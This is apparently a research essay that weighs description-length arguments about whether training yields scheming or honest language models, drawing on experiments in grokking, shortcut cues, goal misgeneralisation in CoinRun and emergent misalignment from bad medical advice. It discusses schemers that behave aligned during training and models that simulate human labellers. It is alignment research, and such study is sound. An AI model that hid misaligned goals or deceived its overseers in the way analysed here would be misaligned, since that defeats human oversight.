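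The pretraining results suggest low path dependence for a model's ordinary behaviour, especially in larger models. But the BERT models also looked almost identical until researchers tested them on sentences where two strategies gave different answers. Alignment arguments are about such cases, so the BERT result is more relevant to them than agreement on average text is, although BERT is a small, old model.

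### Starting from a pretrained model

All 100 BERT models started from the same pretrained weights, so the random-weight prior doesn't apply directly to them. For one common kind of fine-tuning we can work out exactly what replaces that prior. Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from the model they started with. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer x to some question, π(x) the probability under the trained model, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximise

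J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

where the sums run over all possible answers. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β determines how heavily the penalty counts.

Korbak and colleagues showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the best possible π is a Bayesian update of the starting model. To see why, define

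π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β ln(π*(x) / π₀(x)) + β ln Z

If we put this into the formula for J, the terms with π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z − β Σ π(x) ln(π(x) / π*(x))

The first term doesn't depend on π. The remaining sum is the KL divergence from π to π*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. So J is highest when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for agents that take a series of actions. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), gives the result in the form used here, with β written out.

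The prior is thus the starting model's own probability for each answer, and the reward acts as the evidence. For two answers A and B, Z cancels:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

A reward advantage is therefore worth (r(A) − r(B)) / (β ln 2) bits. Suppose A is an honest answer, B is the answer a mistaken labeller would have given, and A earns 0.5 more reward. With β at 0.05, the advantage is worth 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.693), or 14.4 bits, which multiplies the odds of A over B by about 22,000. If B is ahead by 10 bits in the starting model, A is ahead by 4.4 bits at the optimum, or about 21 to 1. If B starts 20 bits ahead, it is still ahead at the optimum by about 48 to 1.

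These bits have a clear advantage over Christiano's, because developers can calculate them by running the starting model. But an answer has a short description in this code if the starting model is likely to give it, regardless of the length of the algorithm that produces it. As in the experiments with random weights, models that behave identically count as the same, whatever their goals.

Under this formula, doubling the difference in reward between the two answers doubles the number of bits, from 14.4 to 28.9. When Hubinger said that doubling the pressure against deception gains only one bit, he was doubling the odds. Doubling the reward difference has a much stronger effect if the trainers can tell the two answers apart. If both answers earn the same reward, the optimum keeps the odds the starting model gave them.

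### Stopping early and exploring poorly

The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training may stop well short of it. If a run has shifted the odds by only 6 of the 14.4 bits when it stops, an answer that started 10 bits behind is still 4 bits behind. The result then depends on the number of steps as well as β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which Hubinger co-wrote, notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance.

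Poor exploration is a more serious problem for unlikely answers. The formula assumes that training uses the reward for every possible answer, but in practice the model learns from the answers it produces. An answer 20 bits down in the starting model has a probability of 2^(−20), so it turns up about once in a million attempts. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 attempts is about 9 per cent. Unless training makes the answer more likely by reinforcing similar ones, its reward advantage has no effect, whether that advantage is worth 14.4 bits or 1,000.

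The network must also be able to represent π*. Its weights affect its answers to many questions at once, so raising the probability of one answer can change the probabilities of answers to other questions, which the formula treats separately. This matters most for questions that never come up in training, because the objective J has no terms for them and so doesn't determine the odds between an honest answer and a labeller's answer. Those odds depend on how changes to the weights carry over from the training questions, and we can't predict that from the starting model's probabilities alone.

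## Measured description lengths of trained networks

A language model's probabilities give a measured number of bits for each answer it might produce, but Christiano's and Hubinger's arguments depend on the number of bits in a model, or in one part of it. Researchers can measure the description length of a whole network in several ways, but most give only an upper limit, because a 4,000-bit description of a network doesn't rule out a 400-bit one.

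### Sending labels without sending the network

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in the standard MNIST training set, but only Alice has the labels. Sending the labels without a model takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per label, and 199,000 bits in total. Alice could instead send a trained network first and then use it to encode the labels in fewer bits, as in the two-part score. But a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits at the usual 32 bits per weight. Even with special compression techniques, the weights of a good digit classifier took more than 400,000 bits.

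Prequential coding avoids sending the weights at all:

1. Alice sends the first few labels at 3.3 bits each.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same network on those labels with the same random seed, so they get identical weights.
3. Alice uses the network's predictions to encode the next block of labels.
4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat the process until Bob has all the labels.

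The best network needed 4,100 bits to encode all 60,000 labels and classified 99.5 per cent of new digits correctly. For the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, the code took 45,300 bits instead of 166,000.

Those totals cover the labels and the network together. To estimate the network's share, we subtract the bits that the labels would take for someone who already had the final network:

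L(network) ≈ Σ (loss on each item before training on it − final network's loss on that item)

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this as the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a network's loss is 3.3 bits on each of the first 1,000 labels, 0.3 bits on each of the next 1,000, and 0.05 bits on each label after that. If the final network's loss is 0.05 bits on every label, its description length is 1,000 × 3.25 + 1,000 × 0.25, or 3,500 bits. The same method gives the digit classifier a length of at most 4,100 bits, between the 1,000 and 10,000 bits that Christiano invented for his two heads.

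The measured length depends heavily on the code. Blier and Ollivier also used a variational code, which describes each weight by a bell curve instead of an exact value, and trained networks to make that code short. It still took 22,200 bits for the digits, 18,100 more than the prequential code. The prequential code also has a weakness, because a large network predicts badly when it has seen few examples. On the photographs, one network was encoding each new label in fewer bits than the uniform code after about 1,000 labels, but it needed 5,000 labels to bring its total below the uniform code's. Some of the measured length therefore comes from early mistakes that the final network no longer makes.

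Finzi and colleagues, who use this method to estimate epiplexity, call it useful but "not rigorous". One difficulty is that both terms in the subtraction are upper limits, so their difference can be too high or too low. Yang and colleagues have since proved that the prequential regret, roughly the area described above, is an upper limit on a genuine code length for the parameters. Their code gives parameters a short description if the training algorithm is likely to produce them from the given inputs.

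That makes the theorem awkward to use in a bit-counting argument, because if "short" means "likely to come out of training", then training favours short models by definition. This is the circularity in Carlsmith's murderer example. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) also stresses that such a quantity is relative to a learning algorithm and doesn't measure meaning or internal representation.

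### Compressing language models

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues measured the area under the loss curve for Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For a model with N parameters, the area was roughly 600,000 × √N bits, which means a model with a billion parameters would contain at most about 19 billion bits. Rounding each weight to 4 bits gives a smaller upper limit for the same model, 4 billion bits. The loss-curve limit grows more slowly with model size, and the researchers expect it to become the smaller one between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

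Rounding also raised the loss by a fraction of a nat per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the 4 billion bits describe a slightly different model from the original. Rounding might remove a behaviour that appears only in rare situations while barely changing the average loss.

Researchers mostly want such lengths for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. If the possible loss on one document lies in a range of width Δ, and there are m independent documents, then with probability 1 − δ,

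true loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

where L is the network's length in bits in a prefix code chosen beforehand. The bound is useful only if it is lower than the loss from guessing at random.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, got a useful generalization bound for a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They started from random weights, which anyone can reproduce from the seed, and restricted training to changes that a list of 5,000 to 200,000 numbers could specify. They then rounded each number to one of 11 or 17 values. The longest list therefore takes at most about 820,000 bits, and a further compression step shortens it.

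The resulting bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. Without the restriction on training, the bound was 70.76, which is worse than guessing and therefore useless. But the compressed model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token on new text, compared with 4.35 for the ordinary model, and produced ungrammatical strings of words. The short description therefore describes a much worse model than developers would train.

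*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) attributes the need for severe compression to the small number of documents. Treating each token as a data point gave useful bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. For a typical case with 3 bits per weight, Finzi and colleagues calculate that the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss in that case is about 2 nats per token, and guessing gives a loss of about 11.

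A few thousand bits make almost no difference to bounds like these. For a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, an extra 9,000 bits raises the largest term by about three millionths of a nat per token. The bounds also apply only to text like the training text, on which the direct translator and the human simulator are both supposed to do well. A short description guarantees good prediction on such text, whether or not its shortness played any part in SGD finding the model.

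Researchers could instead include description length in the training objective. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that, for transformers, there are objectives whose minimum gives the best possible compression of any dataset, up to an additive constant, as resources grow. A network that reached this minimum would satisfy the main assumption of a bit-counting argument by design. But the paper finds such objectives hard to optimise, and the unspecified constant raises the same problem as the constant in the invariance theorem.

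### The probability of drawing a trained network

The experiments with random weights counted how often each function appeared, which is impossible for a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead start from a trained network and estimate the volume of the region around it in parameter space where its behaviour stays nearly the same. They move the weights in a random direction, record the distance at which the predictions differ from the original ones by 0.01 nats on average, and repeat this in many directions to estimate the volume. They weight the volume by the distribution of starting weights to get the probability P that a random draw from that distribution would land in the region, and −log₂ P is a description length.

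For the Pythia model with 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. That is 39 bits per parameter, more than the 32 that a computer typically uses to store one. Some of the excess could be real, since weights that have grown far beyond their usual starting size are improbable under the starting distribution. But the method also tends to underestimate the volume, which overstates the description length.

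The estimate is too small because the region is much longer in some directions than in others. Suppose half its axes have a radius of 1 and half have a radius of 100. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the narrow ones limit its length to about 1.4. But the region has the same volume as a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of 1 and 100. With n parameters, the estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about 7^n, which adds 2.8 bits per parameter, or 87 million bits for this model.

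Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling the flatter directions more often, using information the optimiser already collects during training. They show that a large overestimate of the volume is extremely unlikely, so the method that gives the larger volume is more accurate. But they can't tell how far their best estimate is from the true volume.

The measured length also depends on how much change in behaviour one allows. In the Pythia model, halving the tolerance divided the volume by about 2^(n/2), which adds roughly 15 million bits. The researchers compared behaviour on just 10,926 tokens of text, so a change to the weights that affects behaviour only on other text counts as no change.

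Despite these errors, the method ranked two networks in the order that a preference for simplicity would predict. Scherlis and Belrose normally trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, and trained another to make mistakes on a set of held-out images, as in the experiment that Belrose and Pope cite. The overfitted network ended up with the smaller volume, and so the longer description, even when the researchers measured both networks on ordinary training images, where they behave alike. Early in training the order was the opposite, because the pressure to make mistakes slowed learning. It reversed at about the step where the loss on the held-out images and the loss on ordinary test images diverged sharply.

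This supports Hubinger's reply to the overfitting parody in a network far larger than the one with seven inputs. A volume is still only part of what determines the outcome of training. For two regions A and B with equally low training loss, Scherlis and Belrose write the odds that training ends in A as

log₂ [P(A) / P(B)] = log₂ [V(A) / V(B)] + log₂ [D(A) / D(B)]

where V is the probability of landing in the region by a random draw and D is how much training concentrates networks there compared with random draws. A difference in description length gives the first term. The second is the optimiser's own bias, and a gap of 9,000 bits in volume decides the outcome only if the second term doesn't cancel it. The researchers think it likely that the second term isn't zero for real networks. They suggest measuring the volume of starting weights that lead to a given final behaviour, which would give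 the probability of SGD producing it almost exactly.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, also starts from volume, but studies how fast it shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings around a minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss there. For small ε,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. Take a model with two parameters. If both matter in the ordinary way, λ is 1, so making the tolerance 100 times tighter leaves a hundredth of the volume. If one parameter has no effect, λ is 1/2 and a tenth of the volume remains. In a model without such redundancy, λ is half the number of parameters, and in neural networks it is lower.

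The theory then gives each region of parameter space a free energy, which is minus the logarithm of its share of the Bayesian posterior, up to a constant that is the same for all regions. With n training examples and a loss of L per example at the region's minimum, the free energy is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that there is a two-part code whose length has the same leading terms as the free energy. The code divides the possible models into cells about 1/n apart in behaviour and gives shorter codewords to cells that take up more of the parameter space. The term λ log₂ n is the number of bits needed to specify the model accurately enough, and it grows with n because more data justify a finer grid. The network's own parameter-function map determines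 the codeword lengths, so there is no need to argue that the network's biases resemble those of Python.

A model's description length then depends on the number of training examples, n. If two models fit equally well and their learning coefficients differ by 100, their description lengths differ by 100 × log₂ n bits, which is about 1,990 bits at a million examples and 2,990 at a billion. Every tenfold increase in data adds 332 bits. So if the translator and the simulator did fit the data equally well, more data of the same kind would widen the gap between them, whereas an ordinary simplicity prior would leave it unchanged.

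If the fits differ, the order can reverse as the number of examples, n, grows. If the more complex model's loss is lower by 0.001 bits per example, the simpler model has the shorter description until 0.001 × n exceeds 100 × log₂ n, at about 2.1 million examples. Urdshals and colleagues point out that such reversals have a well-developed explanation in Bayesian learning, while similar changes during SGD training are so far an empirical finding.

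To estimate λ, researchers use a method that Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, made practical for large networks. They start at the trained weights w*, take many small gradient steps with added noise, and include a pull back towards w* so that the weights don't wander off. If the surrounding region is roomy, the noise hardly raises the loss, and λ is small. The estimate is

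λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the noisy steps − loss at w*)

where β sets how strongly the loss counts against the noise. The method gives accurate answers for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose true λ is known from theory.

The estimates for language models are harder to believe. Urdshals and colleagues get estimates in the hundreds for Pythia models with millions to billions of parameters, and list these as "unrealistic values". They set nβ to 30, so by the formula an estimate of 150 means the noise raised the loss by 5 nats per token, although the theory is about tiny increases. The estimate also depends on β, and the only theoretically justified value makes the procedure unstable. They therefore compare estimates only between training stages of the same model.

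The researchers rounded the weights of each saved version of a Pythia model more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5, and recorded how many distinct values per weight they needed. Over a large part of training, that number rose with the estimate λ̂, and a straight line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation. Both quantities rise steadily as training goes on, and the fits leave out some of the saved versions, which makes the close fit less convincing. The result suggests that λ̂ tracks complexity during a run, but not that its size in bits is right.

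The formula for free energy also omits terms that grow more slowly than ln n. Since n is finite and ln n is never large, those terms could differ between two real networks by more than the λ terms do. Dmitry Vaintrob argues that in the practical regime the free energy isn't controlled by regions around a singular minimum. He points to a result that each neuron's input weights are, to a first approximation, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, so the free energy depends on having a fixed number of degrees of freedom per neuron. Urdshals and colleagues note that their framework doesn't yet explain abilities gained from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the stages at which a model might acquire the goals Hubinger discusses.

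### From parameter volume to program length

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, tries to connect these volumes with the lengths of programs. He considers a Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform distribution over a network's weights, and proves that for any setting w* and any tolerance ε,

total error on N items ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + total error of w*

Here C(w*, ε) is −log₂ of the fraction of parameter space that gives nearly the same answers as w*. It resembles the forecaster's guarantee from minimum description length, with volume in place of an assumed code. Unlike λ, it requires the answers to match on every input the learner might meet, not just on average over the training data. The bound therefore still holds when the questions change after training, which is when a translator and a simulator would give different answers.

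If C were always close to the length of the shortest program that computes the same function, an estimate in Python bits might carry over to networks. Bushnaq thinks the shortest program is probably not much longer than C, since a program can simulate a network. For C to be not much longer than the shortest program, every short program would need a correspondingly large volume of weights, which he calls "likely false" for arbitrary architectures. He tried to prove this second bound for transformers that reason in writing, but couldn't stop the unused weights from interfering with the computation without multiplying the program's length by a factor greater than 1.

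If the factor were 2, the simulator's 1,000-bit program would need at most 2,000 bits in weights plus a constant, and the translator's 10,000-bit program would need at most 20,000 plus the same constant. Both are upper limits, so they wouldn't show which model takes up more of the parameter space. Bushnaq also leaves open how to estimate C for a real network.

### How many bits fit in a parameter

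Carlsmith allowed one parameter per bit when he limited a schemer's advantage to 50 parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits a parameter can store by training language models on random data, which can only be memorised. As the dataset grew, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

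The figure varies with the architecture and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the test on another family of transformers and finds 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits for made-up facts. Over this range, 50 bits would take up between 14 and 64 parameters, and Christiano's 9,000 bits would take up between 2,500 and 11,500, so Carlsmith's rate of one bit per parameter is a reasonable rough guide.

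These are limits on storage, though, and a network need not use its space efficiently. The experiments also give some evidence about when space matters. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised until they reached capacity, and only then began to memorise less and generalise more. This fits Carlsmith's idea that SGD favours algorithms that use fewer parameters because they leave more for other uses. It also suggests that the pressure towards such algorithms is weak while a model has spare capacity.

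### Weighing a part by weighing the whole

The table sets some of these measurements beside one thing that changes each of them.

| Measurement | Bits | Change in method or estimate | Effect in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prequential code, digit labels and classifier | 4,100 | Variational code instead | 18,100 |
| Prequential code, language model with a billion parameters | 19 billion | Weights rounded to 4 bits instead | 15 billion |
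| Volume, language model with 31 million parameters | 1.2 billion | Half the tolerance | 15 million |
| Learning coefficient of 300, a billion examples | 9,000 | A change of 10 in the coefficient | 300 |

The smallest effect, in the last row, is six times Carlsmith's 50 bits and is the only one below Christiano's 9,000. That row's absolute length is also the least believable, since it implies that an entire language model takes no more bits to describe than the gap between Christiano's two heads.

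An argument about two models needs only the difference between their description lengths, so errors in the two volume estimates matter only if they fail to cancel. For the 31-million-parameter model, finding a difference of 9,000 bits requires the errors to agree to within about 7 parts in a million, and finding a difference of 50 bits requires them to agree to within 4 parts in 100 million. The errors depend on the shape of the region around each network, and there is no reason to expect that shape to be the same for two networks that work differently.

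It is more promising to measure the part directly, by counting the bits needed to add a behaviour to an existing network. This is close to Hubinger's L(f | W), with the pretrained weights as W. Lotfi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same, specifying the change with 30,000 numbers. Starting from pretrained weights, they could guarantee an error rate of at most 35 per cent. Starting from random weights, the guaranteed limit was 72 per cent, which is worse than guessing, so the pretrained network evidently contained much of what the task required.

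The list can be far shorter. Urdshals and colleagues cite a finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that 200 numbers were enough for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with 335 million parameters, to reach 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on a task. Those numbers take up 6,400 bits at 32 bits each, and would take up 800 if 4 bits each were enough. These measurements are about the size that Christiano guessed, although the choice of precision alone changes the total by 5,600 bits.

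Researchers could apply the same method to his two heads. They would fine-tune one copy of a model to give true answers and another to give the answers of labellers who make known mistakes, then compare the shortest lists that work. This would replace guesses about the two description lengths with measurements, although each measurement would be only an upper limit, in a code based on random directions in parameter space, and would cover only questions whose true answers the researchers know.

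A goal is harder to isolate in this way, because fine-tuning adds a behaviour and a schemer behaves the same in training as an aligned model. Scherlis and Belrose mention work that estimates the learning coefficient for components of a network, which would help if a goal occupied an identifiable set of weights. They also hope that volume estimates will eventually help to detect scheming. Their overfitted classifier is an encouraging precedent, since it differed in volume from the normal one even on images where the two behaved alike. But the researchers had made both networks and knew which was which, and they measured only the total difference between the two, with no separate figure for any one part.

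## Experiments in which two rules fit the same training data

Researchers can test a comparison of two rules' bit counts without measuring the description length of a whole network. They choose training data that both rules fit, use the rules' bit counts to predict which one a network will learn, and test the trained network on cases where the rules disagree.

### Memorising and generalising

A network that groks gets every training question right long before it does well on new ones. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain this delay in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* by comparing the efficiency of two solutions. In their main task, a network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113, so there are 113², or 12,769, possible questions. The network can store the answers to its training questions or learn an algorithm that answers every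 question. Varma and colleagues call the mechanism inside the network that carries out either solution a "circuit".

A network that already gets every training answer right can still lower its loss by giving those answers with more confidence, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. With θ for the weights, training minimises

prediction loss + (c/2) × |θ|²

where c is the strength of the weight decay and |θ| is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A circuit is efficient if it gives confident answers with a small norm. When a network contains both circuits, gradient descent can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking occurs when the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

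The theory also predicts a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient. Each new training question gives the memorising circuit another answer to store, so it needs a larger norm to stay equally confident, whereas the generalising circuit can already answer the new question.

Varma and colleagues trained some one-layer transformers on random labels, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough data that they relied almost entirely on the algorithm. For a given level of confidence, the norm rose with the size of the dataset in the memorising networks and stayed level in the generalising ones. They then took networks that had learned the algorithm and kept training them on only a small part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, the networks went back to memorising, and their accuracy on other questions fell almost to zero. This "ungrokking" was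 a new prediction of the theory, as was the finding that the critical size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Of another 200 runs, with between 1,500 and 2,050 training questions, at least six ended with middling accuracy on new questions. The theory allows but doesn't require this when the two circuits are about equally efficient.

This theory compares solutions by parameter norm, and comparing them by program length would have given a very different critical size. In Python the algorithm is (a+b)%113, which is nine characters or 72 bits. Each stored answer takes log₂ 113, or 6.8 bits, so memorising is already the longer solution at 11 training questions. Varma and colleagues put the critical size somewhat below 1,500. The Python count correctly predicts that the generalising solution is favoured once there is enough training data, but its threshold is too low by a factor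 of about a hundred.

Under the Gaussian prior that corresponds to weight decay, doubling the decay strength doubles the number of bits for a given set of weights. This doubles any gap between two circuits but leaves a gap of zero unchanged, so the critical size doesn't move. The prediction depends only on which circuit takes more bits, and those bits measure a quantity that training penalises. Christiano's and Hubinger's arguments don't link their bits to the training objective in this way.

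The explanation is incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has another bias with a similar effect. They also point out that their task has one cluster of memorising circuits, one cluster of generalising circuits and nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits that each contribute something different, and none fits the training data by itself.

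### Predictions from compressed code

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested description length more directly. In one of its tasks, a transformer sees a sequence of coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next ball. All the training sequences come from a fixed set of D urns. A memorising predictor works out which of the D urns the balls come from. A generalising predictor estimates the mix of colours from the balls seen so far, as if any mix were possible. The memorising predictor has the lower loss on the training urns, but its description must include all D of them.

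The researchers wrote out the code and data for each predictor, ran several compression programs on them, and took the smallest result as the predictor's length K. They then assumed a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where the exponent β allows for the difference between code and a transformer's weights. After n training steps, the odds of the memorising predictor M over the generalising predictor G are given by

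ln [P(M) / P(G)] = γ × n^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

where ΔL is M's advantage in average loss. The first term is the evidence from the data, which grows with training, and the second is the penalty for M's extra length. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the transformers' own predictions. With these three numbers, the formula closely matched the behaviour of the transformers throughout training, including under conditions that the researchers had left out of the fit. In a second task, linear regression, it accounted for 97 per cent of the variance in the transformers' predictions on average.

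The formula also explains why some transformers generalise for a while and then stop. Early in training the penalty matters most, so the transformer behaves like the shorter predictor. Later the evidence outweighs the penalty, and the transformer memorises instead. The time before this change grows faster than the number of urns.

This is strong evidence that compressed length can help predict what SGD learns, at least when there are two known candidates. But β, the rate at which bits affect the odds, is fitted afterwards and varies between networks. It was smaller in wider transformers, so the same extra length changed the odds less. Predicting a large model's behaviour from bits would therefore require knowing its β first.

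An exponent other than 1 also undermines a step that Christiano and Hubinger both rely on. Suppose β is 1/2. Christiano's two heads, at 10,000 and 1,000 bits, then have penalties of 100 and about 32, so the gap shrinks from 9,000 bits to 68. If we include the trillion-bit world model in both lengths, the gap is

√(10¹² + 10,000) − √(10¹² + 1,000) ≈ 0.0045 bits

which makes the two models almost equally probable. Bits that two models have in common cancel only when β is exactly 1. The value of 1/2 is only an illustration, and Wurgaft and colleagues did not study models with a common part of this kind. They do describe the simple relation they assume between program length and complexity in a transformer as a crucial limitation.

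Their method also requires a complete list of the plausible predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar task with four candidates, two that memorise and two that generalise. When there were few sequences to memorise, the network briefly followed the cruder memorising strategy before settling on the better memorising strategy. Comparing only the best memoriser and the best generaliser would have missed that stage.

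### Colour and shape

It is harder to guess how many bits each rule takes when the rules concern images. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) made training sets in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images that combined these features in other ways. For example, if the training images with label 1 are all small and those with label 3 are all blue, the label a network gives a small blue object shows whether it relies on size or colour.

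Three very different kinds of network relied overwhelmingly on colour in ten runs with different starting weights. To measure each rule's complexity, the researchers looked for the smallest network in one family that could learn it with less than 1 per cent error on the training images.

| Rule | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

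This ranking matches the order in which one kind of network, a ResNet, used the four cues. The ranking would have been hard to work out from a verbal description of the rules. These networks needed at least 59 times as many parameters to learn orientation as to learn size, even though orientation is a single angle and sounds about as simple.

The ranking is less reliable for smaller differences. Scimeca and colleagues also took networks that used each cue, shifted their weights by various distances, and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that used colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that used orientation switched cues most easily. But networks that used shape returned to it after larger shifts than those that used size, although shape needs almost four times as many parameters. In photographs of faces, the known cues were ethnicity, gender and age, and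 none of them fully explained how the networks got the labels right. The researchers suspect the networks used another, unlabelled cue.

The order can also depend on the network, as it did in Teney and colleagues' experiment with digits beside coloured bands.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues seemed to find the same preference for colour in a game. They trained an agent, a network that controls a character, to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

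Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find out why agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line. They noticed that shrinking the picture to the size the agent receives made lines vanish about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. In a simpler maze without this problem, most agents still preferred the yellow gem, but many preferred the line when it was green.

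The explanation seems to be that an agent can learn to find the yellow line in two ways. It receives a picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object is bright in both the red and the green grid, so either grid is enough. An agent that uses the red grid has trouble detecting a green line, so it goes to the gem. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between them, although some had no strong preference. The agents' training differed only in the random seed.

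"Go to what is bright in the red grid" and "go to what is bright in the green grid" are equally long in any ordinary language, so a bit count that compared these two rules would have predicted the even split. But someone who thinks of the choice as between colour and shape would not have listed either rule. The choice of grid is also only a partial explanation, since an agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line.

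Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If each run were a draw from a simplicity prior, a rule nine bits longer than its rival would appear about once in 512 runs. With a gap of that size, the shorter rule would be a good prediction for any single run, but the longer rule could easily appear at least once in hundreds of runs.

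### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a game in which the character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and went skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

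"Go right" sounds simpler than "go to the coin", so someone using a bit-counting argument might well have predicted the result. But Langosco and colleagues didn't measure how many bits either rule takes, and they suggest that an agent may instead learn some substitute goals because it practices them more often. In another of their games, an agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Keys may have become a goal because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward, and description length doesn't take that frequency into account.

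Putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coin over just the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. These results support the earlier point that data can outweigh an inductive bias. They also count against treating all possible goals as equally likely, because the agents learned something close to the intended rule even though a vast number of strange rules would fit the altered levels and fail elsewhere.

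Other cases need more varied training data. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, so going to the corner no longer always worked. The agent still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. Varying the data also requires trainers who can tell the two rules apart, which Christiano's trainers can't do where their best labelling process fails.

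The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The same training gave the two parts different goals. Anyone calculating a single length for "the goal" would have to specify which part's goal they mean.

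*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests for a similar pattern in later experiments. On levels that separate the intended goal from the substitute, the agents that did badly were still good at reaching the substitute, although training had never rewarded it directly.

### Broad and narrow misalignment

A language model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one subject, such as medicine, can start to give harmful answers in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The medical training data fit both "give bad advice" and "give bad advice if the question is medical". The second rule is the first with a condition added. Models tend to learn the first, which is shorter in English.

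Ed Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, tried to train a model to give bad advice only on medical questions. They first fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. They then mixed in good advice on other subjects, but the model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. To remove the general misalignment, they had to dilute the bad advice so much that the model gave it on fewer than 5 per cent of medical questions.

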